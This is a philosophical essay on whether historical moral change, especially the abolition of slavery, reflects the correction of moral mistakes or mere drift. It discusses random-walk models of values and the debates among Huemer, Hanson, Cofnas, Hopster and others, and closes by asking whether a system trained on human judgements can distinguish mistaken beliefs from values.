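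Alasdair MacIntyre tried to describe how one tradition can defeat another without relying on premises that its rival rejects. A tradition sometimes runs into problems that it can't solve by its own standards. A rival defeats it by solving those problems and explaining why the first tradition couldn't. Lavoisier did roughly this with the weight of metals. In morality, the method fits slaveholding republicans such as Brisbane, and it needs no premise that they rejected. But it works only on a tradition that is already in difficulty, so a critic can't use it against a slave society whose members see no problem.

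Charles Taylor required less of the losing side in a dispute. He argued that we can show one view is better than another by showing that moving to it from the other corrects an error, such as a confusion or an oversight, even if neither view meets an absolute standard. He also thought that moral opponents share more than philosophers tend to assume. He observed that even the Nazis didn't openly reject the ban on murder. Instead, they made excuses for why it didn't protect their victims, which critics can challenge.

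Sometimes the two sides share fewer premises. Taylor discussed the execution of Robert-François Damiens, whom the French authorities publicly tortured to death in 1757 for stabbing Louis XV. The cruelty made sense to people who believed that such a crime violated a cosmic order, which the punishment had to restore. Later generations stopped believing in that order, so they no longer had that justification for the cruelty. Whether this change corrected an error depends on whether such an order ever existed. The judges would have rejected the critic's premise that it didn't, but that premise is a claim about the universe, not just an assertion that torture is wrong.

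### Where the analogy with science holds

Moral and scientific judgement are most alike in that existing beliefs influence what people observe. Someone without the concept of cruelty can't recognise an act as cruel, just as someone who has never heard of protons can't recognise a proton's track. This alone isn't a reason to distrust moral observation, because it would equally be a reason to distrust physics.

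Science can also test a theory with instruments that don't depend on it. Lavoisier's balance would have given the same readings to a believer in phlogiston. The nearest equivalent in morality may be the testimony of the people affected, such as the accounts that critics of slavery collected from people who had escaped it. Such testimony is good evidence about claims like "the slaves are content", but it can't settle how much their contentment matters. A reader who thinks it doesn't matter can accept every word of the testimony and still hold that view.

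Scientific theories can also predict things that nobody expected. In 1818 the French mathematician Siméon Poisson, who thought light consisted of particles, worked out that the rival wave theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Moral views often come with predictions too. Many defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would refuse to work, and emancipation tested this. But such a test bears on the moral view only if that view depended on the prediction. It is hard to think of an observation that would have counted against Aristotle's moral views in the way that Arago's spot counted against Poisson's view of light.

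Williams's contrast is most exaggerated when it comes to shared standards. Srinivasan cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists agree on values such as accuracy and simplicity but apply them differently, so the values don't always determine which theory to choose. Phlogiston illustrates his point. The English chemist Joseph Priestley produced oxygen himself, called it "dephlogisticated air", and still believed in phlogiston when he died in 1804. The old theory even had an advantage. It explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, since all metals were thought to contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory had no comparable explanation.

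Still, Priestley and Lavoisier were trying to explain many of the same results, and later chemists could add more. The moral cases vary more in how much the two sides share. Brisbane shared enough standards with the abolitionists for them to change his mind, while a consistent Caligula shares almost none. History may therefore contain some moral corrections that closely resemble scientific ones and others that fit no scientific model.

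### Is mathematics a better comparison?

Mathematics might seem a fairer comparison for ethics than chemistry, because mathematicians don't observe numbers. Justin Clarke-Doane argues that ethics and mathematics have more in common than philosophers usually assume. Mathematicians agree about which theorems follow from which axioms, but some have disagreed about the axioms themselves, such as the axiom of choice in set theory. He argues that if disagreement about first principles undermines moral realism, it should be a problem for mathematical realism too.

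Smyth's demand for a theory of error gives a reason to resist this comparison, because mathematicians can often say where somebody went wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a case that the proof didn't cover. Kempe admitted that Heawood was right. The theorem turned out to be true, but everyone involved could see exactly where the proof had failed. Slaveholders rarely admitted they were wrong, and their critics had nothing as precise to show them.

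The reply is weaker for axioms. Nobody has found a mistake in the reasoning of people who reject the axiom of choice, so mathematicians may lack a theory of error here, just as moralists often do. But they can avoid this problem because, as Williams points out, every consistent piece of mathematics is part of mathematics, even if it is trivial or useless. Geometers who assume that parallel lines never meet and geometers who assume otherwise can both be right, because they describe different kinds of space. Mathematicians can likewise study set theory with or without the axiom of choice.

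Two consistent moral systems can't coexist so easily. A philosopher could truly say that slavery is wrong according to one system and permissible according to another, but a legislature voting on abolition in 1833 would still have had to decide which to follow. Clarke-Doane recognises this difference, and thinks that the question of what to do remains open even after we have accepted every consistent system as true in its own terms.

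## Could mere change look like progress from where we stand?

Suppose historians scored European moral views for each of the past nine centuries and found them coming closer and closer to present-day ones. This trend alone wouldn't show progress. Any series of views that ends with ours has to reach ours eventually, so even values that changed at random would seem to have been heading towards us.

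Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met a form of this objection when he urged people to make ethical decisions that would still look good after much more moral progress. He reports in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that a common reply was that future generations will judge us harshly, as we judge our ancestors, but only because people's values change randomly.

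### Why a random past seems to approach us

Take a single value, such as the importance a society gives to personal honour, and imagine scoring it with a number. Every century the score goes up or down by one point, with equal chances, and no step depends on any other. If s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ are the steps of the last n centuries, each either +1 or −1, then their sum is the difference between today's score and the score n centuries ago. Squaring the sum shows how large the difference typically is:

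(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² + cross terms such as 2s₁s₂

Each squared step equals 1, so the squares add up to n. Each cross term is as likely to be +2 as −2, so the cross terms average zero. The expected squared distance is therefore n, and the typical distance is the square root of n. The typical distance was 3 points nine centuries ago, 2 points four centuries ago and 1 point a century ago, and it is 0 now.

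The approach even seems to speed up. The typical distance takes five centuries to fall from 3 to 2, three centuries from 2 to 1, and one century from 1 to 0. Someone looking back might conclude that moral progress had accelerated in modern times, although nothing in the model improved or accelerated.

The same calculation applies to the future. Our descendants' values will typically be 1 point from ours in a century and 3 points in nine centuries. To us this would look like decline. But a historian living then would see the past approaching her own values, and would place us among the people who hadn't reached them yet.

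A single value can depart from this pattern. In almost half of these walks, the score nine centuries ago was only 1 point from today's. The pattern is more reliable when we add up many values, because their individual movements partly cancel out. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses a model of this kind in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025). He imagines 26 values, each scored between −1 and +1, so one society might score racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On a limited scale like his, the distance from today's values can't grow forever, and beyond a certain point all of the remote past would look about equally foreign.

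The fact that values have grown more like ours over time is no evidence that moral errors were corrected, because we would see the same trend if values had drifted at random. This does not show that they did drift at random.

### Telling a random walk from a trend

A better test is based on the direction of each step, not on the distance from us. In a random walk, an upward step is equally likely to be followed by another upward step or a downward one. Five successive steps would all go in the same direction by chance only one time in 16, since the first can go either way and each of the other four has a one-in-two chance of matching it.

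A one-in-16 chance is less impressive if we searched many values for the run. Among 26 independent values, we should expect one or two to show such a run by chance over any five centuries, and those may be the ones we remember and write books about. To avoid this bias, historians would need to choose the values before checking which way they had moved.

Values may also have momentum. An anonymous reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested a random walk in which a step in one direction makes the next step more likely to go the same way. If each step had an 80% chance of repeating the last one, five steps in a row would go the same way about 41% of the time, but their direction would still depend on a random first step. Schwitzgebel agreed that trends within a culture might have such inertia, which is why he thinks comparisons between cultures are more informative.

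Suppose ten independent societies all move the same way on an issue. If each were equally likely to move either way, the other nine would all match the first by chance only once in 512 times. Momentum within each society wouldn't explain the agreement, because separate random walks should gather momentum in different directions.

Real societies are not independent, though. After 1807, Britain used treaties and its navy to press other states to give up the slave trade. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle* that copying successful cultures has made the world's cultures much more alike. If each of the ten societies followed one of three independent leaders, all ten would agree by chance one time in four. If they all followed the same leader, we would learn no more from their agreement than from that leader's own history.

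Schwitzgebel also proposes testing for "magnetic" values. If the right score for some value is +0.8 and societies slowly learn this, those that start near +0.8 should stay nearby, and those that start at −0.6 should move towards it, perhaps with some setbacks. If values follow a random walk, no score should be especially hard to leave. He asks, for example, whether societies that have rejected the worst kinds of racism seldom go back. He acknowledges that a proper survey would be difficult because it would have to cover many cultures over centuries or millennia.

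Failing these tests wouldn't rule out correction either. Suppose a society learns slowly, moving one point in the right direction in 55% of centuries and one point in the wrong direction in the other 45%. On average, it gains a tenth of a point per century. After twenty centuries it should have gained 2 points, but random wandering would typically amount to about 4.5 points and easily hide the gain. The gain would only match the wandering after 100 centuries, which is longer than anyone has kept written records. Averaging ten independent societies would cut this to ten centuries, which is another reason it matters whether societies are independent.

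Passing the tests is also limited evidence of progress, because directed drift passes them too. If growing wealth raised a score by one point every century in all ten societies, every step would go the same way. The record would be just as regular if wealth had pushed people towards slavery. So even if Huemer is right that the liberal trend "is not a random walk", it may not be a correction. Hanson replies in *Testing Moral Progress* that rising wealth explains the trend better.

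Schwitzgebel added a similar point to his post after the philosopher François Kammerer raised it. History might have an arc that isn't moral, such as the growing dominance of capitalism. Another reader suggested that larger cooperating groups defeat smaller ones, so that people's loyalties widen from clan to tribe to nation and perhaps to all of humanity. This case is harder to classify because it depends on whether morality is largely a matter of cooperating. If it is, the force that widened people's loyalties would have tended somewhat to favour better values, but if it isn't, the winning groups were merely better organised.

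### Changes that help people and changes that merely move

The model so far treats all values alike. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks values fall into two classes, and that progress and drift have been happening at the same time.

Armstrong's first class includes the decline of slavery, racism and ethnic conflict. In each case, some people who were treated badly are now treated better, and Armstrong thinks people in most periods could recognise this. He imagines asking them whether it would be better for a slave to be free if this would benefit the slave without harming society. He expects nearly everyone in history would have said yes. On his account, most defences of slavery therefore relied on claiming either that some people were better off as slaves, which was almost always false, or that slavery benefited some other group enough to justify it.

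Armstrong's second class contains values that have changed without obvious improvement. Many people in the past would be appalled that we rarely see our second cousins and prefer gossip about celebrities to gossip about our neighbours. They might admit that our courts are fairer and more efficient than private revenge but still ask why we have become too meek to defend our own honour. Armstrong also includes pairs of opposed virtues, such as honesty and tact, or pride and humility. Cultures balance these differently, and he sees no reason to think they are getting better at it. He expects the first kind of change to continue as people gain knowledge and resources, and values of the second kind to keep moving away from ours.

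This would partly solve the vantage-point problem, because it measures change by a standard that people at both ends of the period accept. If values followed a random walk, changes that harmed people by this standard should be about as common as changes that helped them. But Armstrong's question leaves out what people disagreed about. As one of his readers objected, freeing a slave always means that somebody loses the use of the slave. A planter could agree that freedom was better for the slave and still deny that it justified his own loss.

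Armstrong gives two reasons for expecting further improvement, and they suggest different explanations of it. The change may be a correction if people treat each other better because they know more, but it could be directed drift if they do so because they have more to spare.

His two classes overlap as well. Giving up the code of honour changed people's ideals of character, but it also saved men from dying in duels and women from being killed by their relatives. The same change can therefore include both a benefit that almost anyone would recognise and a shift in ideals that is neither better nor worse.

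### Was slavery a value or a mistake?

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, pressed Armstrong on why family loyalty and slavery belong in different classes. Armstrong regarded loyalty to one's extended family as at least partly a terminal value, something people value for its own sake. Dai replied that if there are no moral facts, slavery rested on terminal values too. Slaveholders gave their own welfare more weight than their slaves' welfare, and racists gave their own race's welfare more weight than other people's. Correcting all the false claims about slaves' abilities and happiness would not remove these preferences. Dai saw no reason why favouring one's race couldn't be a terminal value if favouring one's cousins is one.

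Armstrong answered that people who value family life usually think it is good for other families too, whereas a slaveholder didn't think it would be good for his neighbours to enslave *his* children. He conceded that racism could be a terminal value, and suggested that slaveholders might have developed it to justify slavery, which they had first wanted because it was useful.

Dai thought some people did value slavery as part of a way of life, and he cited speeches from the secession crisis. In 1860 William Harris, whom Mississippi had sent to persuade Georgia to secede, said his state would rather see all its white men, women and children burned on a single funeral pyre than accept equality with Black people. Harris was trying to win over an audience and probably exaggerated, but people don't usually talk this way about an arrangement they support only for profit.

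Armstrong's answer works better for slavery than for racial favouritism. Someone can consistently hold that every race ought to favour its own members, just as every family may favour its own. Armstrong also assumes that a value is more respectable if a person would extend it to everyone, a moral view that a committed racist may not share. So if there are no moral facts, nothing in the exchange shows that such a person is mistaken.

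Dai feared that if there are moral facts after all, people who assumed otherwise might build an AI that faithfully learned a value like racism from them.

### Hanson's warning about cultural drift

Hanson judges moral change by adaptiveness, roughly whether a culture's norms help it survive and spread, rather than by whether the change brings people closer to present-day values. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change that nothing steers towards adaptiveness. This includes both random walks and a steady return to the habits of hunter-gatherers, so the term covers both undirected and directed drift.

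*Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* argues that cultures stay adaptive only if there are many of them, unsuccessful ones die out, and their circumstances don't change too fast. By its account, the world a few centuries ago had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which frequently faced famine, plague and war, and the economy took a millennium to double. The world now has a few large cultures that are too rich and peaceful to die, and the economy doubles every twenty years. Companies still adapt well, because one firm can try a new practice while others watch. But a culture punishes people who depart from its basic norms, such as those about marriage or religion, so only whole cultures can test alternatives to them.

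Hanson puts more of the blame on activists than he used to. According to *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, artists and intellectuals saw the prestige that scientists and businesspeople gained from innovation, and began to seek it by changing norms. An engineer soon finds out whether a new machine works, but the effects of a new norm on a culture may take decades or centuries to appear. Hanson's examples of new norms include those against slavery and corporal punishment and in favour of democracy. He would have preferred people to change their methods freely and leave their basic aims alone.

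Falling birth rates are his clearest evidence of decay. He expects the world's population to start shrinking in about thirty years and innovation to grind to a halt afterwards, while the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, whose numbers double every twenty years, gradually replace everyone else. He suggests three remedies:

- letting capitalism run most areas of life
- governing small groups by market bets on how well they will survive and spread
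- governing large groups by market bets on when they will achieve some great goal that a collapse of civilisation would prevent

*The Arc of Moral Authority* adds that people would then have to treat market prices as their main moral authority, as they once treated tradition and now treat conscience. *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* acknowledges that earlier writers also wanted to manage cultural evolution deliberately, but says they offered no concrete mechanism for getting governments to do it well.

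*Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the best reply. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection has worked as it should, so it is unclear from whose point of view this is a problem. Hanson's specific worries are about losing things that people in his own culture value. The post argues that he could therefore just say that liberal societies have too few children to last, without appealing to a perspective outside those societies.

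Hanson answered that he does want to protect what people value in their own culture, and takes the outside view to show them that it is in danger. He added that the fall of a culture this global would probably be very destructive. This answer is coherent, but it reduces adaptiveness to a means of keeping other things. *Five Slogans* supports that reading, because it advises people who want to preserve democracy or gender equality to build them into cultures that can survive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which Hanson's interviewer wrote after a podcast with him, is sympathetic to his diagnosis but points out a related tension. Hanson wants to save some cherished values from natural selection, yet he blames the decline on people's willingness to defy it.

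The forecast is uncertain too. The same article cites United Nations projections in which the population peaks only around 2080. It also quotes Robert Boyd, a leading scholar of cultural evolution, who thinks scientific institutions have made innovation much less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

Adaptiveness is a poor guide to whether rejecting slavery corrected a moral error. Slavery lasted for millennia in successful societies, so it has a longer record of survival than abolition does. If survival were enough to make a norm right, the early abolitionists would have had good reason to accept slavery.

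People can sometimes learn that a practice is harmful without waiting for the culture that has it to die. A reader of *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* listed several harmful practices that societies tried and then gave up. Early industrial cities, for example, sent children to work in factories under the supervision of strangers. People saw the harm within a few generations, and governments banned the practice once families could afford to live without the children's wages. Wealth made the change possible, but people had also learned something about what factory work did to children. They could learn it because they already wanted their children to be healthy, whereas many planters had no such concern for their slaves.

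## Does the spread of liberal values show that mistakes were corrected?

Liberal values have spread across much of the world in the last few centuries. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that the best explanation is that these values are correct. By liberalism he means a broad moral outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Almost all moral philosophers now share this outlook, as do many people who wouldn't call themselves liberals.

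### The argument from convergence

Huemer cites trends toward liberal values on many issues. He reports estimates that between 10% and 30% of people in what he calls primitive societies were killed by other people. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Most governments have abolished torture, women have gained the vote, and the British and French empires have collapsed. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

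He thinks this can't be a random walk, because the changes have gone in the same direction for centuries, have reached nearly every society and fit together. Someone who believes that people are moral equals has a reason to oppose slavery and to support votes for women. Explaining each change separately would require a large coincidence. For example, slavery may have become inefficient in industrial economies, but that wouldn't explain why torture also lost support.

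Huemer then compares ethics with science. Early societies disagreed about how the Earth was formed, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree. If people can discover moral truths, however slowly, societies should come to agree about those as well. He sees no good explanation for the moral agreement if there are no such truths.

The comparison depends on societies having moved closer together. Hanson objects in *Testing Moral Progress* that the evidence shows that values changed, but not that they converged. Suppose three societies score 1, 3 and 5 on a scale of liberal values and later score 4, 6 and 8. All three have become more liberal, but they disagree as much as before. Societies have converged on abolishing slavery, at least in law, since every country has now done so. But Hanson doubts it is obvious that societies disagree less about values in general than they did thousands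 of years ago.

### How moral truth could change a society

Huemer thinks people can know some moral truths by reasoning alone, as they do in mathematics, even though moral facts don't cause anything. Emotions and upbringing distort everyone's moral judgement, but some people's less than others'. These people notice a few of their society's errors, though rarely all. John Locke, for instance, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Huemer thinks reformers like Locke tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. The next generation starts from the reformers' position and can notice a few more errors.

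This is how the injustice of slavery is supposed to explain its abolition:

1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people were likely to recognise eventually that it was unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices they consider seriously unjust.
5. So they were likely to abolish slavery.

Huemer's account includes a theory of error. He points out that evolution and culture would have led people to favour their own group and approve of seizing other people's land, whether or not this was right. Belief in moral equality goes against these biases, so he thinks it is more likely to come from reflection. If he is right, liberals differ from their ancestors in a way that avoids explanatory symmetry.

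He also responds to the worry that most people now reject slavery only because they were brought up to. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old have never seen the evidence either. They know it because their culture found it out by a reliable method, and he thinks people know that slavery is wrong in the same way.

But if someone doubts their figure for the Earth's age, geologists can describe how they reached it. His critics dispute the moral equivalent, which is the first step of the argument above. His claim about reformers also needs more support. Many writers and political leaders defended slavery, so influence alone wouldn't have favoured the better side.

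### Self-interest, empathy and peace

Cofnas (2019) argues in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that moral truths aren't needed to explain why people have converged on liberal values. No nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed lets one adult man give orders to another, and all of them require people to share food, particularly the meat of large animals. He infers that our ancestors banded together against would-be tyrants because nobody likes being bullied. Hierarchy returned after people settled and began farming, because large populations couldn't function without leaders, and the most militaristic states destroyed or absorbed their neighbours. Most people still disliked being dominated, but an army was much harder to resist than one strong man. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to the much older values of foragers rather than a discovery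 of moral truths.

Self-interest explains why people demand rights for themselves more easily than why they grant them to others, so Cofnas adds three further forces. First, people who live in close contact tend to empathise with one another. Second, one group's success encourages others. In 1780, for example, an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Third, governments in richer societies get better at preventing violence, and people who rarely see violence become more upset by it.

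The last point removes some of the evidence for Huemer's view. Between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, the US murder rate fell by about half, and as Cofnas says, nobody thinks Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly in that time. He applies the same reasoning to war. A warrior from the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with very high rates of killing, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their enemies. They already knew that war was horrible but needed someone to enforce a truce.

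Cofnas also notes that liberalism largely stops at national borders. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, yet 57% of likely voters in a 2017 survey thought this was too much and only 6% thought it was too little. This is roughly what we should expect if contact and self-interest drive the trend. Huemer could answer that people haven't finished overcoming their bias towards their own group, but he would then need to explain why this bias has been so much harder to overcome than others.

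The debunking explanation is weakest on empathy. Cofnas argues that empathy evolved because it led animals to help relatives and partners who would return the favour, so we have no reason to expect it to reveal moral truths. But eyesight also evolved because it helped animals reproduce, and they can still use it to find out where things are. Empathy can likewise make people notice facts they had ignored. A Londoner moved by a drawing of a slave ship had learned how tightly the traders packed people into it. If she already thought such suffering needed a very good justification, she had corrected a mistake by her own standards.

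Cofnas could accept this, since he is arguing against the inference from convergence to independent moral facts. He concludes that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor antirealism. Whether people corrected a mistake is a different question, because most antirealists also allow that people can be wrong about what their own values imply.

### One connected process

*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) disputes the claim that so many liberal changes would be a coincidence if they didn't correct mistakes. Similar changes need a special explanation only if they happened independently, and these didn't. Campaigners for racial equality and for sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights, and the Indian independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together through the United Nations before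 adopting it in 1948.

Copying explains why societies moved together but not why they moved in a liberal direction, as Hopster acknowledges. He suggests that the direction came from causes many societies shared, such as industrialisation, better communications and the experience of two world wars. He also thinks moral norms usually help people solve problems of cooperation, so societies that face similar problems will often find similar solutions. For example, people who regularly deal with strangers of other ethnicities have a use for norms that protect strangers, and wage labour gave employers an alternative to slavery.

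Reasoning is also part of this explanation. Hopster suggests that moral reformers stand out for their skill at applying principles consistently to new cases, and need no special access to moral truths. But people can't tell from consistency alone which of their views to change, and Hopster grants that demanding consistency can make them less inclusive. He relies on other influences, such as lessons from history, to explain why reasoning took the direction it did.

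Those lessons make it harder to classify the change as either correction or drift. Hopster says that historical experience taught people which norms lead to flourishing and which to suffering. A European who thought racist doctrines harmless in 1930 could have learned by 1945 that they were harmful. If he already cared about what happened to the victims, he would have corrected a mistake even if there are no independent moral facts. Someone else could have adopted the same view in 1950 because his neighbours had, without learning anything.

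### Hanson's tests of moral learning

If people really are learning moral truths, their moral beliefs should change the way other learned beliefs do. Hanson derives three implications, assuming that people revise their beliefs rationally. Moral views should change fastest when people get the most relevant information. People should also learn mainly from one another, so moral learning might explain a change in the world's average view but little of the difference between countries at any one time.

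The remaining implication is that rational opinions should follow a random walk, with no steady trend. Suppose a woman in 1780 thinks there is a 30% chance that slavery is wrong. She is about to read a book that will leave her either 90% sure or 10% sure. If she is reasoning well, she must give the first outcome a probability of 25% and the second a probability of 75%, because

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

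She can't expect the book to make her more confident on average, because if she did, she should already be more confident. Yet the changes Huemer describes have been steady for centuries.

This is less damaging to Huemer than it looks. Suppose the woman holds 1,000 different claims with 30% confidence, and that her confidence is accurate, so 300 of them are true. After reading, she will be 90% sure of 250 claims, of which 225 are true. She therefore becomes more confident in 75% of the true claims (225 of 300). She can't predict which way her opinion on any claim will move, but someone who knew which claims were true would see her opinions tend towards them. Huemer also doesn't think past people were rational learners, and a society that was slowly overcoming a bias would show a steady trend.

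The differences between countries are a more serious problem. Hanson reports that national values vary along two main factors, one of which is strongly correlated with national wealth. Nations score higher on that factor as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the score. He thinks this factor accounts for much of the liberal trend, and that wealth is mostly the cause.

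Huemer had argued against a similar idea by pointing out that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. One reply is that a society's wealth could make its members more liberal even though an individual's own wealth doesn't. This would fit the data Hanson describes, in which people who hold more of these values aren't richer than the average for their nation. Medical spending follows a similar pattern, since rich societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine than poor ones, but rich people spend a smaller share than their poorer neighbours.

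Still, wealth could spread liberal values by helping people learn. Rich countries have more schools, newspapers and travellers, and their citizens may have become more liberal because they heard from people they used to ignore. Hermann similarly thinks that changes in people's social and economic conditions, and in what they are able to know, are the main drivers of moral progress. To tell whether a change was a correction or directed drift, we therefore need to know how wealth helped cause it, not just that it did.

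### Could self-interest lead people to moral truth?

The debunking explanation assumes that people who pursue their own interests aren't tracking moral truth. Arvan (2021) questions this in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*. He accepts that Cofnas has undermined the case for moral facts that are independent of what people want. But some philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes think moral truths are facts about what it is rational for people to do, given their own aims. If they are right, a process driven by long-term self-interest might lead people to the moral truth.

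The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, argued that people compete for scarce goods and that markets, though useful, produce harms such as pollution and concentrated power. He thought a rational person would want an agreement to limit these harms, and that others would freely accept only one that treated them fairly. In Arvan's own theory, people can't know how their lives will go, and murder, theft and lying often end badly for those who commit them, so it is prudent to avoid such acts and to deal fairly with others. He adds that these theories describe different mechanisms, so historians could find evidence for one over another.

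A slaveholder didn't need anyone's free agreement, though, because he could use force. Arvan replies that oppressed people tend to revolt in the long run, which gives their oppressors a reason to treat them better. But slavery lasted for millennia, and he admits that some slaveholders may have benefited from it all their lives. For them, owning slaves might not have been a mistake in his sense, which is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain why abolition was progress. Arvan says this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances.

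The historical evidence also supports the theory less than Arvan suggests. He compares it with the evidence for gravity, where each observation that fits the theory gives it some support. If historians found that societies gave up slavery because it no longer served people's interests, that would confirm his prediction about behaviour, but Cofnas would have predicted the same thing. The two disagree about whether morality consists of such interests, and historical evidence cannot settle that question.

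### Moral facts that have effects

In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, Luco (2019) argues that natural and objective moral facts plausibly caused some progressive changes. He thinks these facts concern what impartially promotes well-being among people in a social dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do. As Arvan summarises the theory, moral thinking evolved to help people cooperate and involves judging what is good for everyone in a group that can keep expanding.

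A theory like this can explain the end of slavery more directly than Huemer's can. If slavery was wrong because it harmed people's well-being, then what made it wrong also gave enslaved people reason to resist and witnesses reason to object.

Arvan objects that facts about well-being and cooperation only describe the world, so Luco still has to explain why people *ought* to promote everyone's well-being, even if moral thinking evolved for that purpose. Arvan thinks Luco must appeal either to a further, non-natural moral fact, which would again be open to debunking, or to people's own interests. A naturalist might reject both options and say that being wrong is just being harmful in this way, as being water is just being H₂O. But a slaveholder could agree about all the harm slavery did and still reject that definition.

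If harm to well-being drives moral change, as the theory suggests, the most harmful practices should come under the most pressure, even when their victims have little power. If practices end mainly when their victims gain power, self-interest explains more of the change.

### Progress without independent moral facts

Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, agrees with Huemer that moral progress is real and that biological evolution is too slow to explain it, but he draws the opposite conclusion about independent moral facts. He argues that too much moral thinking depends on what he calls contingent influences, which have no reliable connection with such facts. For instance, people copy their own group, absorb its prejudices and reason from values that may be wrong.

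He then presents a dilemma for philosophers who believe in moral facts that are independent of people's attitudes and have no effects. If the contingent influences have no connection with the facts, they have almost certainly led people away from them. If there is a connection, these philosophers must explain it, and Leffler thinks their explanations will be worse than those of ordinary social science. He compares Huemer's account with the hypothesis that trade makes nations think better of one another and so makes them more peaceful. The trade hypothesis predicts more peace where trade has grown. Huemer's account doesn't predict when or where anyone will grasp a moral truth, and an observer may be unable to tell someone who has grasped one from someone who has embraced a falsehood.

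This complaint is fair but a little overstated, because Huemer does predict that reformers will be less biased than their contemporaries and that change will come in small steps. Historians could check fairly easily whether change came in small steps. Checking whether reformers were less biased is harder, because historians would need a measure of bias that didn't treat agreement with the reformers as a sign of good judgement.

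The views that survive Leffler's argument include naturalist realism, some expressivist views and constructivism, on which moral truths depend in some way on the standpoint of people who make moral judgements. Philip Kitcher offers another way to believe in progress without independent moral facts. He thinks the function of moral norms is to make people more responsive to one another and help them cooperate, so norms can improve by doing this better. On this account, the abolition of slavery counts as progress only if slaves are among the people whom norms are supposed to help cooperate, since slave owners could have said that slavery helped them cooperate with one another.

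Leffler assumes that moral progress has happened and asks which theory explains it best. Someone who already thinks abolition was progress can therefore use his argument to decide which kind of moral theory to prefer, but it can't show a sceptic that liberal values spread because people corrected moral mistakes.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The timing of abolition is some evidence against Huemer. People had argued against slavery long before the British campaign, so if their arguments revealed a moral truth, it is puzzling that they persuaded so few. Hopster cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. But wage labour was also evidence against the belief that slavery was necessary, which Williams attributed to most ancient Greeks. To see whether people learned from this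 evidence or merely found slavery less profitable, historians could compare those who had money in slavery with those who had none. If people were correcting a mistake, those with nothing to gain from the new system should have changed their minds too, and should have mentioned the success of free labour as a reason.

Who led the change also matters. Hopster argues that if moral truths resembled difficult mathematical ones, small groups of experts would have discovered them, whereas groups demanding what they were owed drove most changes. This counts against Huemer's emphasis on intellectuals but not against Elizabeth Anderson's view that societies learn when the powerful have to listen, because she would expect the people who suffer from a practice to be the ones who expose it.

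Concern for groups that can't make demands is a better test of whether self-interest explains the change. Cofnas notes that people around the world have become more concerned about animals, which can't protest, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Empathy could explain concern for dogs and calves, but it is a less likely explanation for growing concern for fish or shrimps, whose distress few people recognise. If people came to care about fish and shrimps mainly because of evidence that they feel pain, that would look more like learning.

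Hard times would test whether liberal values depend on wealth and safety. People who lose their savings don't start to doubt the age of the Earth. If they quickly gave up liberal values whenever they became poor or frightened, those values would look more like a response to comfort than a discovery. If they kept them, that would be weaker evidence that they had learned something, because people also keep habits that have lost their purpose. Cofnas mentions that parts of the American South still have elements of a "culture of honour", in which men answer insults with violence, although it developed among herders who had no effective police to protect their cattle.

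It is also unclear whether arguments change minds at all. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) concludes that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. If opinion polls showed that people moved fastest towards the positions with the strongest arguments about harm and fairness, arguments probably had some influence. But this still wouldn't show that people had corrected a mistake, because growing safety might have made them care more about harm and so find those arguments more persuasive.

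Comparing true and false claims of harm would be more revealing. Witch hunters also said they were protecting their neighbours. If false claims change moral opinion as easily and as lastingly as true ones, the process doesn't favour correction, even when it happens to produce liberal results. If false claims tend to lose their influence once people can check them, and true ones don't, at least part of the change is learning.

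## Can a system that learns from human judgements tell a mistake from a value?

A magistrate in Jamaica in 1780 might uphold slavery in every dispute he hears because he thinks it is just, or because he cares about justice but believes the planters who tell him that their slaves are content. A computer system trained only on his rulings could predict the next one perfectly without identifying his values, because the rulings depend both on those values and on how he gets from them to a decision.

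### One set of rulings, many explanations

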